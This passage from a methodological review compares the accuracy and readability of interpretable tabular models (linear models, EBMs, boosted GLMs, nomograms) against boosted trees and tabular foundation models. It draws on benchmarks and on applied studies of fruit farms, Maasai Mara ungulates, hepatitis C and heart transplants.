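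The tuning budget affects which model ranks first. In Erickson and colleagues' benchmark, CatBoost, a boosted-tree package, came first when each model used its single best setting, but neural networks overtook it when predictions were averaged over settings. Averaging can also make a readable model less readable, because the average of several EBMs' probabilities, unlike the average of their log-odds, is no longer a sum of curves.

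Researchers have to combine results from datasets with different scales. They can rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks, but this ignores the size of the differences. If model A beats model B by 0.001 in AUC on nine datasets and loses by 0.05 on the tenth, A has the better average rank (1.1 against 1.9) even though B has the higher average AUC.

TabArena's main measure is Elo, a rating system from chess, which also counts only wins and losses. The expected share of datasets on which A beats B is

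1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) cautions that ratings from different benchmarks are not on a common scale.

TabArena also reports a score gap, which *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a newer model, defines as

(the model's error − the lowest error of any method) / the model's error

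averaged over the datasets. For a yes/no outcome the error is 1 − AUC. A model with an AUC of 0.90 on a dataset where the best method reaches 0.92 therefore has a gap of 20%, which sounds larger than a difference of 0.02.

### Readable models against each other

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods on 216 real datasets. They ran nine methods on the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and seven on the 79 with a yes/no outcome. Both groups included EBMs, decision trees, nearest neighbours and a neural additive model. In each of four rounds they trained on half of the rows, tuned on a quarter with up to 50 settings per method, and tested on the remaining quarter.

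For numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked significantly above every other method. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with the neural additive model and a lasso with polynomial terms. Linear regression, the lasso, decision trees and nearest neighbours ranked last. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, however, EBMs' lead over symbolic regression was small and no longer significant.

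For yes/no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the results of the other methods, including logistic regression, overlapped. Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the yes/no decisions didn't change this. Billa and colleagues suggest that performance depends on where each model draws the boundary between overlapping groups, which varies from one dataset to the next. The lack of a clear ranking may also be partly because a yes/no outcome carries less information than a number, which makes it harder to tell two models apart with the same number of rows.

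Linear regression did worst on datasets with strongly nonlinear relationships. All the methods performed about equally well when a single predictor was strongly correlated with the outcome.

This study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model instead. Compared with more flexible readable models, linear models were substantially less accurate for numerical outcomes and slightly less accurate for yes/no outcomes.

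### Lines, curves and pairs

Discussions of accuracy often group three kinds of boosted model together as "interpretable". A boosted linear model has one slope per predictor, a boosted spline model has one curve per predictor, and an EBM with the software's default settings adds surfaces for many pairs of predictors. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested linear models, EBMs without pairs, EBMs with pairs, XGBoost and a neural network on the same six datasets. The EBM without pairs is a fair stand-in for boosted splines. *NODE-GAM* (2021) compared four kinds of additive model, including splines, on medium-sized datasets and found that they performed similarly, with splines best in average rank.

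The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better) for the first three datasets and the AUC (higher is better) for the other three.

| Dataset | Linear | Curves | Curves and pairs | Better of XGBoost and neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
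| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| High income in census data (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

On the diabetes and Titanic data, even the linear model matched the black boxes. On the census data, it was about 0.02 behind, and adding curves closed the gap. On the bicycle data, adding curves cut the linear model's error by 30%, and adding pairwise interactions then halved the remaining error. The interactions probably helped because rentals peak at rush hour on working days but not at weekends, and a single curve for the hour can't follow both patterns. Boosted splines without interactions had more than twice the black box's error on these data, so the finding that EBMs nearly match black boxes doesn't extend to them.

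Koike left XGBoost at its default settings, which probably understates it. Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, tuned it, used 1,000 random splits per dataset, and fitted their EBMs without pairs. On six datasets with a yes/no outcome, the average AUC was 0.855 for logistic regression, 0.877 for the EBM and 0.888 for XGBoost. A random forest averaged 0.875, so here the additive model matched one of the standard black boxes. On three datasets with a numerical outcome, they reported the share of variance explained:

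| Dataset | Ridge regression (linear) | EBM without pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 0.844 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| House prices in California | 0.591 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| Wine quality | 0.287 | 0.419 | 0.458 |

Fitting curves closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between the linear model and XGBoost on all three regression datasets. AUC and the share of variance explained are different scales, and that difference could account for part of the contrast with yes/no outcomes. Comparing relative reductions in error narrows the contrast but doesn't remove it. XGBoost cut the linear model's unexplained variance by 56% and 60% on the two housing datasets and by 24% on the wine data. For yes/no outcomes, it cut the average 1 − AUC by 23%.

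#### Where linear models fall far behind

Logistic regression does worst on outcomes with several categories. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports macro F1, which scores how well a model finds each category without false alarms and then averages those scores. Logistic regression scored 0.782 against XGBoost's 0.815 on census income, and 0.701 against 0.716 on German credit data. It scored 0.476 against 0.942 on types of forest cover, and 0.224 against 0.638 on phases of hand gestures.

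They also report 0.358 against 0.974 on a small dataset that rates cars, but that gap is suspect. In a 2021 benchmark by Coors and colleagues, a penalised logistic regression had a log-loss (the average negative log-likelihood) of 0.161 on the car data, close to a random forest's 0.144. All the predictors are categories, such as price level, so the results may differ because of how each team turned them into numbers. Fitting a single slope across numbered categories gives a much cruder model than fitting a separate coefficient for each category.

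### autocompboost: boosting in three stages

Coors and colleagues ran that benchmark to test autocompboost, a system that prepares data, tunes itself and fits a model by component-wise boosting. Their hypothesis was that most tasks don't need a black box. The system fits the model in three stages, each of which starts from the predictions of the one before:

1. **Single effects.** Each numerical predictor has a straight line and a curved deviation from it as separate base-learners with equal degrees of freedom. Each categorical predictor is one base-learner.
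2. **Pairwise interactions.** A random forest of 500 trees, each only two splits deep, picks out promising pairs, and boosting chooses among them.
3. **Deep trees.** Boosting adds large trees to fit whatever the earlier stages missed. This part is a black box.

A stage ends when the loss on held-out data has failed to improve twice in a row.

A stage's share of the gain is the fall in loss during that stage divided by the total fall, as with likelihood-based importance. Coors and colleagues treat a small share for the trees as a reason to trust a reading of the other two stages. On the census income data, those two stages accounted for 82% of the gain.

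The total is autocompboost's own gain, though, not the best achievable gain. The benchmark by Coors and colleagues shows how much this matters. It covered 29 datasets, 18 of them with a yes/no outcome, and compared versions of autocompboost with penalised logistic regression, random forests and several automated systems, such as H2O AutoML, which tunes and combines many models. The table gives the AUC on some of the datasets and the average over all 18.

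| Dataset | Rows | Penalised logistic regression | autocompboost, readable stages | autocompboost with deep trees | H2O AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 748 | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.786 | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.909 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.937 |
| Speech sounds | 5,404 | 0.813 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
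| Particle collisions | 98,050 | 0.680 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.814 |
| Average of all 18 | | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.845 | 0.885 |

Coors and colleagues call their system very competitive on most tasks, which seems generous. Its readable version was within 0.03 of H2O on half of the 18 datasets, but penalised logistic regression beat it on 12. On the census data, the full system with trees did no better than logistic regression and was 0.022 behind H2O. The readable stages produced 82% of the full system's gain there, but that gain was too small to beat logistic regression or match H2O.

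The additive form can't be the main reason, because a model with lines and curves contains every linear model as a special case. Zhao and Welsch reached 0.921 on census income with an EBM that had no pairwise terms. The fitting was more likely at fault, perhaps because it stopped too early, after two poor steps in a row. Coors and colleagues say that their tuning could be improved and that their handling of outcomes with several categories was inefficient. Penalised logistic regression had the lower loss on 10 of the 11 datasets with such outcomes.

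Linear models did worse than more flexible ones on the speech and particle data, as they had on the bicycle data. Curves and pairwise terms improved the AUC over logistic regression by 0.093 on the speech data and 0.065 on the particle data, and H2O was a further 0.06 to 0.07 ahead. But penalised logistic regression came within 0.01 of H2O's AUC on six of the 18 datasets, which ranged from 748 to 96,320 rows. On three of the six its AUC was at least 0.988, which left little to gain, and on a fourth neither model did much better than guessing.

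### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

TabArena is a broader comparison of readable models with the best black boxes, because it includes linear models and EBMs as well as boosted trees. By late 2026, however, the strongest competitors were tabular foundation models.

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many tables, usually artificial ones, to predict outcomes in new tables. During pretraining, a program generates millions of small datasets, each by drawing a random network of causes and effects and choosing one variable as the outcome. The model receives some rows with their outcomes and has to predict the outcomes of the rest. To use it, an analyst supplies a real table of rows with known outcomes together with the new cases, and the model predicts their outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. It produces no equation for that dataset that an analyst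 could read directly.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such model, with about 29 million parameters, and published the TabArena standings for October 2026. The table shows them beside the 2025 results. The gap is the average difference in score between a method and the best method on each dataset.

| Method | Elo, 2025 | Gap, 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Gap, October 2026 |
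|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM (foundation model) | – | – | 1781 | 6.6% |
| TabAbax (foundation model) | – | – | 1676 | 11.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 1411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% | 1359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | – | – |
| Linear models | 919 | 30.6% | – | – |

In 2025, the ratings implied that an EBM would beat XGBoost on 29% of datasets and that a linear model would do so on 5%. On a dataset where the best method had an AUC of 0.920, the average gaps in score would put XGBoost at 0.912, the EBM at 0.907 and the linear model at 0.885.

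A year later the boosted trees were twice as far behind the best method, because the best methods had improved. Both packages' gaps imply that the lowest error on a typical dataset fell by about a tenth. By a rough calculation, the same change would widen the EBM's gap from 14% to about 23% and the linear model's from 31% to about 37%. Choosing a readable model therefore means giving up more accuracy relative to the best methods than it did a year earlier, even though readable models have not got worse. The foundation models' lead kept growing in November, when *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported a rating of 1904 for its own model, 94 points behind LimiX-2-1016.

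TabFM's lead over LightGBM is smaller under harder conditions. Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes splits by time and by group, so a model may have to predict outcomes for later years or for people from a group absent from its training data. The ratings imply that TabFM beats LightGBM 89% of the time on TabArena and 67% of the time on BeyondArena. Most applied models are used in conditions more like BeyondArena's, since analysts fit them to past cases and use them on future ones.

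*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes a foundation model easier to inspect by replacing its last layer with a weighted average of the training outcomes. A doctor could then see, for example, that a prediction of 70% came mostly from a dozen earlier patients. Accuracy on 55 datasets was on par with that of existing foundation models. The weights show exactly how much each patient contributed, but the network still determines which patients count as similar, and the model gives no odds ratio or curve for any predictor.

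### From an average to one dataset

If an EBM beats XGBoost on about three datasets in ten, an analyst needs to know whether theirs is one of them. Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the difference in score between two methods from features of the dataset, such as its size, the strength of the best single predictor and how far the relationship is from a straight line. This worked for most pairs of methods when the outcome was numerical, but it rarely did better than guessing the average difference for yes/no outcomes, which are the usual case for odds ratios.

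The remaining option is to fit both models to the data in question and compare them over many random splits, using the same rows for both models each time. In the German credit data, with 1,000 people, Zhao and Welsch found that an EBM's AUC varied between random splits with a standard deviation of 0.024, while XGBoost's average lead was 0.023. An analyst who scored the two models on different test sets could easily pick the less accurate model.

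*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that Elo gives every dataset equal influence, and argues that aggregate scores hide models that are irreplaceable on particular datasets. An average also doesn't show how much errors matter in a given application. A difference of 0.01 in AUC might matter a lot when screening a million people and not at all in a study of 500.

Benchmarks also start from clean, finished tables. When Zhao and Welsch deleted half of the entries in the test rows of three datasets, the AUC fell by an average of 0.093 for logistic regression, 0.056 for XGBoost and 0.052 for the EBM. Billa and colleagues tested their models on a range of outcomes left out of the training data, and the lasso held up relatively well, though EBMs still ranked near the top. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that adding better predictors by hand could change their rankings. Such work helped in Rudin's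 example of the electrical grid, and a readable model may make it easier to see which predictors need repair.

None of these scores measures how well anyone understands the model. Billa and colleagues counted coefficients and tree nodes as a rough measure of complexity, but only within families of similar models, because they saw no objective way to compare a tree with an equation. An EBM therefore counts as readable regardless of its size. With the default settings Koike used, the bicycle model could have up to 65 surfaces in addition to its 13 curves. Koike's alternative allows only 15 simple hills and valleys, each a function of at most two predictors. Its error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the curves alone and 49.4 for the full EBM.

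## Applied studies of boosted and black-box models

Researchers who model farms, animals or patients have no known equation to check their results against. Their papers still show which readings of a model analysts publish and how far the conclusions go beyond what the model can support. Obster and colleagues used a study of fruit farmers to demonstrate, on real data, how boosted GLMs can be read directly.

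### Financial vulnerability on 801 fruit farms

The farmers grew peaches in two regions of Tunisia or cherries in two regions of Chile, with about 200 farmers in each region. Interviewers spent about an hour with each farmer after the harvest. Farmers judged for themselves whether they were financially vulnerable to each of five hazards: hotter summers, warmer winters, less rain, drought and extreme weather. Those five yes/no answers were the outcomes. The predictors included region, irrigation, debt, age, education, the farmer's goals, and which sources of information the farmer used and trusted.

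Obster and colleagues randomly set aside 30% of the farmers, about 240, for a final test. They fitted four boosted logistic models for each hazard on the other 561 and chose the stopping iteration by 10-fold cross-validation.

1. The component-wise model has one base-learner for each variable, all with one degree of freedom.
2. The sparse-group model adds a base-learner for each group of related variables, such as all the questions about economic assets.
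3. The parallel interaction model adds 1,366 interactions, and all of them compete with the single variables at every step.
4. The two-step model runs the component-wise model to its stopping iteration and then continues boosting with interactions only.

The interactions pair 22 of the variables, such as region, age and debt, with the rest. They would need more than 4,000 coefficients, and the data cover 801 farmers. Because interactions far outnumber single variables, one of them will often fit best by chance when both are candidates for selection. Obster and colleagues designed the two-step model to prevent this. Its second stage starts from the first model's fitted log-odds, so an interaction can enter only if it explains something the single variables did not.

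#### A group against its members

The sparse-group model needs a rule to keep groups from being selected too easily. *Sparse-group boosting* (Obster and Heumann, 2022) does this through degrees of freedom. A single variable gets α and a group gets 1 − α, where the mixing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. At each step, a single variable's improvement in fit is the ordinary least-squares improvement multiplied by its degrees of freedom, so a small α makes single variables less likely to be selected.

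Suppose a group has three uncorrelated questions with equal spread, and fitting each alone by least squares would improve the fit by 6, 3 and 3. The penalty divides the group's degrees of freedom equally among its columns, so the group improves the fit by (1 − α) times the average, which is 4. The best single question improves it by α times 6. At α = 0.5, the single question gives the larger improvement, 3 compared with 2. At α = 0.4 both give 2.4, and at smaller values of α the group gives the larger improvement.

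At α = 0.5, a group of uncorrelated questions is never selected over its best single question, because an average can't exceed its largest member. Obster and Heumann prove this and recommend an α between 1/(1 + p) and 1/2 for such groups, where p is the number of variables. Answers to questions on one theme are usually correlated, and then a group can be selected at 0.5, because what the answers have in common may predict the outcome better than any single answer.

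The farm study used α = 0.5 and a different formula, which also divides the degrees of freedom by the group size p. A single variable gets α/p and its group gets (1 − α)/p. This affects comparisons between groups. The social assets group has 24 questions, so each gets 0.5/24 ≈ 0.02 degrees of freedom. Region is the only variable in its group, so it gets 0.5 if the software counts it as one variable. In the sparse-group model, region would then have 24 times as many degrees of freedom as a social assets question, whereas in the component-wise model each has one.

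### What the AUCs support

The table gives the AUC on the farmers that Obster and colleagues had set aside.

| Hazard | Component-wise | Sparse-group | Interactions in parallel | Interactions in a second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter summers | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.587 | 0.608 |
| Warmer winters | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.705 | 0.713 |
| Less rain | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.500 | 0.852 |
| Drought | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.500 | 0.768 |
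| Extreme weather | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.783 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.613 | 0.745 |

The parallel model does much worse than the others overall, and nearly all of the gap comes from rain and drought, where it selected no variables and gave every farmer the same prediction. On the other three hazards it averages 0.688, compared with 0.702 for the component-wise model.

Obster and colleagues attribute the parallel model's poor results mainly to overfitting. Overfitting could explain the small losses on three hazards, but it is a strange explanation for a model with no terms, particularly for rain, where single variables also available to the parallel model reached an AUC of 0.852. A tuning failure seems more likely, though the paper doesn't settle it.

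They also conclude that interactions improve predictions when added in a second step. Adding them raised the AUC by 0.005 on each of two hazards but lowered it by 0.011 on hotter summers. The test set for warmer winters contained about 67 vulnerable farmers. Moving one of them halfway down a model's ranking would change the AUC by about 0.5/67 = 0.007. So the two-step model did no harm on average, but the data can't show that it helped.

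The sparse-group model's lead is also uncertain. It comes entirely from one of the five hazards, hotter summers, where the AUC rose by 0.037. By the usual formula, an AUC of 0.62 with 240 farmers has a standard error of about 0.036. The difference between the models is more precise than that because they were tested on the same farmers, but a gain on one hazard is weak evidence for the suggestion by Obster and colleagues that groups reflect hidden causes.

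Obster and Heumann later compared the same methods on 12 other yes/no outcomes from this survey, about measures to adapt to climate change, with separate models for each country. Averaged over the outcomes, sparse-group boosting, component-wise boosting and the sparse group lasso, which penalises both groups and single coefficients, predicted about equally well. Sparse-group boosting had the highest AUC in both countries, at α = 0.4 in Chile and 0.2 in Tunisia. Those α values were the best on the test farmers, so the comparison slightly favours sparse-group boosting.

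### Interactions that came and went

After the accuracy test, Obster and colleagues refitted the models to all 801 farmers to calculate importance and count the selected interactions.

| Hazard | Interactions selected in parallel | Interactions selected in a second step |
|---|---|---|
| Hotter summers | 13 | 0 |
| Warmer winters | 38 | 12 |
| Less rain | 48 | 1 |
| Drought | 27 | 16 |
| Extreme weather | 32 | 10 |

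The parallel model had selected nothing for rain or drought on 561 farmers. With 240 more, it selected 48 interactions for rain and 27 for drought, while the two-step model went from none for either hazard to 1 for rain and 16 for drought. Refitting on all the data is reasonable for describing it, since more farmers give steadier estimates. But here the refitted model differs so much from the tested one that the AUC doesn't measure how well the refitted model predicts, and nobody has tested the 48-interaction rain model on farmers left out of the fitting.

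The two methods also disagreed about which interactions matter. For warmer winters, both gave high importance to the interaction between region and the goal of running a profitable business, and to the one between country and farm debt, but they agreed on almost nothing else. For rain, the second step chose only the interaction between agronomic measures and trust in television. Its importance is therefore 100%, but that is a share of the second step's gain, which may be tiny. The parallel model chose 48 interactions, and this was not among them.

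Obster and colleagues' plots, drawn from separate logistic regressions, show that high debt is associated with less vulnerability to warmer winters in Chile and more in Tunisia. Only 96 of the 801 farmers had high debt, an average of 24 per region, so this pattern is uncertain even as a description of the survey. Stability selection could have shown which interactions reappear across random halves of the farmers.

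### Which readings reached print

Region was the most important predictor for all five kinds of vulnerability. Irrigation, economic assets and crop damage on nearby farms also ranked high. For every hazard, region was more important in the sparse-group model than in the component-wise model. This difference may reflect something about farming, but the 24-to-1 advantage in degrees of freedom would also produce it.

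Region is hard to interpret as a predictor. The Tunisian farmers all grew peaches and the Chilean farmers all grew cherries, and different firms interviewed the two groups about half a year apart. Farmers judged their own vulnerability, so region may also reflect how people in each place answer such questions. *Climate Change Impacts on Fruit Farm Operations in Chile and Tunisia* (Pechan, Obster and colleagues, 2025) reports that climate change is a major concern for the cherry farmers, while financial and social issues are more pressing for the peach farmers. Each of these differences would raise the importance of region, and the model cannot separate them.

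Importance also has no direction. Irrigation can rank near the top without any indication of which kind of irrigation goes with lower vulnerability. Obster and colleagues wanted to derive actions that would make farms less vulnerable, and they explain how to get odds ratios and predicted probabilities from a boosted model. But the published paper reports no odds ratios, coefficients or partial effects from any of its boosted models. The only direct readings it gives are importance and a count of the interactions the models selected.

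The study shows that the model can be read directly but makes little use of those readings. Its R code is public and the data are available on request, so someone could still produce a table of odds ratios.

The study also includes no random forest, boosted trees or neural network. It therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the readable models, and it doesn't test its claims about the weakness of post-hoc tools.

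A related analysis by some of the same researchers, *Factors other than climate change are currently more important* (2023), examined how well fruit farms in the two countries were doing financially. Climate factors were of minor importance for prediction, especially for farms already doing well. Trust in information sources and prior ownership of the farm mattered more, mainly in Tunisia. These findings concern prediction and don't support reading the title as a causal claim. If a drought hits all the farms in a region about equally, it does little to help a model distinguish between them, even if the damage is severe.

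### Hoofed animals in the Maasai Mara

Bartzke, Ogutu and colleagues (2025) made fuller use of a boosted model's curves in *Comparative Ungulate Diversity and Biomass Change With Human Use and Drought*. Teams counted ungulates (hoofed mammals such as zebra, wildebeest and gazelles) across 1,475 square kilometres of Kenya's Maasai Mara National Reserve and the grazing land next to it. They did so in November 1999, a drought year, and November 2002, a year of normal rain.

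The researchers wanted to know how the number of species and the total weight of animals (the biomass) in each square kilometre varied with distance from the reserve boundary and 25 other predictors. Between 15% and 23% of the squares had no animals, which no single standard distribution for positive weights can represent. They therefore modelled biomass in two linked parts:

- a logistic model for whether a square had any animals
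- a model with a logarithmic link for the weight, if there were any

The expected biomass of a square is the probability that it contains any animals multiplied by their expected weight if it does. If the probability is 0.8 and the expected weight is 5 tonnes, the expected biomass is 4 tonnes. Each boosting step updated one base-learner in one part of the model, choosing the update that most reduced the negative log-likelihood.

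Bartzke and colleagues chose which interactions to allow beforehand instead of searching for them. Each predictor could have a separate effect for the reserve and the grazing land, and for each of the two years. A reader therefore gets up to four curves for distance, all chosen to address a question the researchers had before they saw the fit. These interactions are much easier to read than a handful picked from 1,366 candidates.

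They published two readings of their models. One is a list of consistent predictors, which boosting selected in at least 70% of random subsets of the data. Distance to the boundary was on the list for most outcomes, along with elevation or distance to occupied homesteads on the grazing land. Dry-season rainfall, cattle, carnivores and vehicles were mostly not on it. The other is a set of predicted curves for distance to the boundary, with the other continuous predictors held at their medians. In 2002, diversity peaked within about 10 kilometres of the boundary. In the drought year, biomass within about 20 kilometres was up to 50% lower than in 2002, but deeper inside the reserve it was up to 31% higher.

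Bartzke and colleagues took the curves from the cross-validated models without the 70% filter because they wanted the most accurate predictions. Using different fits for the list and the curves is sensible, provided readers notice that they differ.

The main difficulty is that distance from the reserve boundary and elevation are correlated on the grazing land, with a rank correlation of at least 0.75. Boosting can split their shared effect between the two curves in many ways that fit about equally well. Holding elevation at its median while distance runs from 0 to 20 kilometres doesn't fix this, because few places have those combinations. Bartzke and colleagues name elevation as a possible confounder and write that they can't attribute causes to particular predictors from their observational data.

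Their recommendations are less careful. They write that the results suggest reducing human use beyond 10 kilometres from the boundary would increase diversity and biomass. This causal claim rests on a curve for distance, which stood in for human use. It may well be true, since other research on the Mara supports it, but the model alone is not enough evidence. The study compares one drought year with one normal year, so the difference between them could also reflect anything else that changed between 1999 and 2002.

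### Progression of hepatitis C

Since Friedman supplied the tools, many analysts have followed the same routine with boosted trees. They fit the trees, rank the predictors by split gain and draw partial dependence plots. Konerman, Beste and colleagues (2019) used this routine in *Machine learning models to predict disease progression among veterans with hepatitis C*. They followed 72,683 untreated patients of the US veterans' health system for an average of seven years, during which 11,616 developed cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver.

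One study of cirrhosis risk compared a Cox model, which is linear in the log hazard, with boosted trees for the same hazard. The researchers fitted each model twice, first to 24 predictors from the latest laboratory tests and patient records, and then to 114 predictors, after adding summaries of the previous two years such as the highest and lowest value of each test. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher predicted risk developed cirrhosis first.

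| Predictors | Cox model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values only | 0.746 | 0.758 |
| Latest values and two-year history | 0.764 | 0.774 |

The trees outperformed the Cox model by 0.012 and 0.010. Adding the patients' history improved the Cox model by 0.018, enough to beat the trees without it. As in Rudin's example of the electrical grid, better data helped more than a different algorithm. For predictions five years ahead, at the researchers' chosen cut-offs, the better Cox model and the better trees had nearly the same error rates. The Cox model correctly identified 71% of the patients who developed cirrhosis and 75% of those who did not, compared with 74% and 73% for the trees.

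The five most important predictors in the larger tree model were the last, highest and lowest values of one blood index, called APRI, and the last and lowest platelet counts. This looks like a discovery about the disease until one reads how the study defined cirrhosis. Few patients have a liver biopsy, so Konerman and colleagues counted a patient as having cirrhosis after two consecutive APRI values above 2. The index is

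APRI = 100 × (AST / 40) / platelets

where AST is a liver enzyme. A patient with an AST of 80 and a platelet count of 100 has an index of exactly 2. The model was predicting a future value of an index from earlier values of the same index and of one of its ingredients. The ranking is correct for the model, and it is useful for anyone who wants to forecast the index, but it gives little independent evidence about what drives scarring.

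The partial dependence plots rely on impossible combinations of values, a problem that earlier simulations would lead one to expect. A patient's last APRI value can't exceed the highest value over the same period, but a plot for the last value sets it to, say, 1.8 for everyone, including patients whose highest value was 0.5. The trees had no such patients to learn from. Where several summaries of one test ranked near the top, Konerman and colleagues plotted whichever had the clearer pattern, so the figures make the model look tidier than it is.

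Reading the fitted model directly would have been a better option. Each tree was limited to interactions between two predictors, so the fitted log hazard is a sum of functions of one or two predictors, the same form as an EBM with pairs. The model with 24 predictors has at most 24 curves and 276 surfaces, and an analyst could have extracted them exactly and read the largest. With 114 predictors there could be 6,441 surfaces, too many to read in full.

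### Heart transplants: turning a black box into a chart

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) took a third approach in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each value of a predictor and converts the total into a risk, so clinicians can use it without software. Pigot and colleagues used their method, PRiSM, to predict the risk of death within a year of a heart transplant, with US registry data on 50,356 recipients.

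1. Train a model, the source, on transplants from 2000 to 2016.
2. Calculate the source's average log-odds as one predictor changes, and as each pair of predictors changes, over the combinations of other predictors in the data. This gives a curve for each predictor and a surface for each pair, as in partial dependence.
3. Treat the curves and surfaces as new predictors, and let a lasso logistic regression on the actual deaths choose and weight them.
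4. Add up the weighted terms and draw the sum as a nomogram.

The third step makes the nomogram a new model rather than an explanation of the source model. Selbæk and Hammer added curves without weights to test how well an explanation describes its black box. Pigot and colleagues instead refit to real outcomes and drop whatever doesn't help predict deaths. The resulting logistic model borrows the shapes of its curves from the source model, so reading the nomogram shows exactly how it works but only roughly how the source model does.

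They could check the second step on models whose correct curves were known. The curves from a logistic regression came out straight, as they should. The curves for IMPACT, a published points score for heart transplants, stepped at the fixed thresholds where the score changes its points, for example at creatinine clearances of 30 and 50 millilitres per minute.

An optional further step shortens the nomogram. A heavier lasso penalty keeps only a few terms, and a small neural network restricted to those terms relearns their shapes from the deaths. The table gives AUCs for 9,255 transplants from 2020 to 2022 that were not used for fitting or tuning.

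| Source model | Source AUC | Nomogram AUC | Nomogram terms | Short nomogram AUC | Short nomogram terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT score | 0.619 | 0.630 | 9 | 0.620 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 | 21 | 0.625 | 9 |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 | 30 | 0.641 | 10 |
| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 | 22 | 0.624 | 8 |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 | 26 | 0.646 | 11 |

Pigot and colleagues decided beforehand that a nomogram should keep at least 90% of the amount by which its source's AUC exceeds 0.5. That means

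nomogram AUC > 0.9 × source AUC + 0.05

The threshold for XGBoost is 0.631, which allows a loss of 0.015. All five full-length nomograms passed, even after allowing for sampling error. Of the short nomograms, only those from logistic regression and XGBoost did.

Pigot and colleagues also fitted additive models directly to the outcome. An EBM reached 0.647 and a spline model 0.645, the same as the best black boxes, and they acknowledge that no black box was needed for accuracy here. The translation is most useful when a hospital already has a validated model that it can't retrain, or when it wants fewer terms, since the short XGBoost nomogram had 11 and the EBM had 42.

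Restricting effects to straight lines reduced performance. Logistic regression was 0.026 behind XGBoost and would have failed the 90% test for replacing it, while the spline model would have passed on its point estimate. A boosted GLM with linear base-learners would probably have performed about as well as the logistic regression. Similarly, in the larger benchmarks, models with curved effects closed much of the gap between linear and black-box models.

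Splitting by date made the test harder and more realistic than the random splits in the farm and hepatitis studies. Between the two periods, the share of recipients who were in intensive care before the transplant rose from 30% to 55%. The number of deaths was 64% to 88% of what the source models predicted. The nomograms were mostly closer, at 85% to 92%. An odds ratio can remain accurate after such a shift even when the predicted risks are wrong, so the intercept needs checking on recent patients too.

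Every model had a lower AUC for Black recipients than for White recipients, by 0.030 to 0.069, and translating a model into a nomogram didn't change this. Clinicians can question each term in a readable chart, but the weakness here probably lies in the available predictors, and examining the terms would not reveal it.

### How much one dataset can settle

Small applied studies often report that a simple model "matched" a complicated one. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) compared three models in 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. The AUC was 0.881 for logistic regression, 0.885 for XGBoost and 0.870 for a random forest. Unusually, the researchers also calculated what difference they could have detected. They had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.031, about twice the gap between their best and worst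 models, and they conclude that their data could not have distinguished the algorithms even if they differed. They still recommend logistic regression for routine use because it is simpler and nothing in the data favours the others. That is a fair argument, provided it isn't taken as proof that the models perform equally well.

In benchmarks, the average gaps between additive models and black boxes are roughly 0.01 to 0.02, so detecting a gap of that size in a single application takes a test set of thousands. The farm study's 240 test farmers were too few. The heart-transplant data were large enough, and the 95% interval for the difference between the neural network's nomogram and the EBM runs from −0.006 to 0.005.

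When two models predict almost equally well, researchers still have to choose which one to interpret. *Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.806 for XGBoost and 0.805 for logistic regression on the same test set, and explains XGBoost with Shapley values. With so small a gap, the researchers could have reported the regression's odds ratios instead, unless the Shapley values revealed a curve or an interaction that the regression had missed. In that case, the useful comparison would have been with an additive model.

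Accuracy on test cases also doesn't validate a ranking of predictors. The farm models for rain predicted well (0.852), but this can't show that region should rank above irrigation, because different models may predict equally well. The best available check is to repeat the analysis on other data, such as new farmers, another year or another hospital. The 12 further outcomes that Obster and Heumann analysed don't provide this check, because they come from the same 801 people.

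Obster and colleagues suggest a more modest use of variable importance that suits a single dataset well. When a problem is new and has many possible explanations, researchers can measure all of them in a fairly small sample, rank them with a boosted model, and decide which to study next. Wrong rankings would then waste some effort but wouldn't lead directly to bad advice for farmers.

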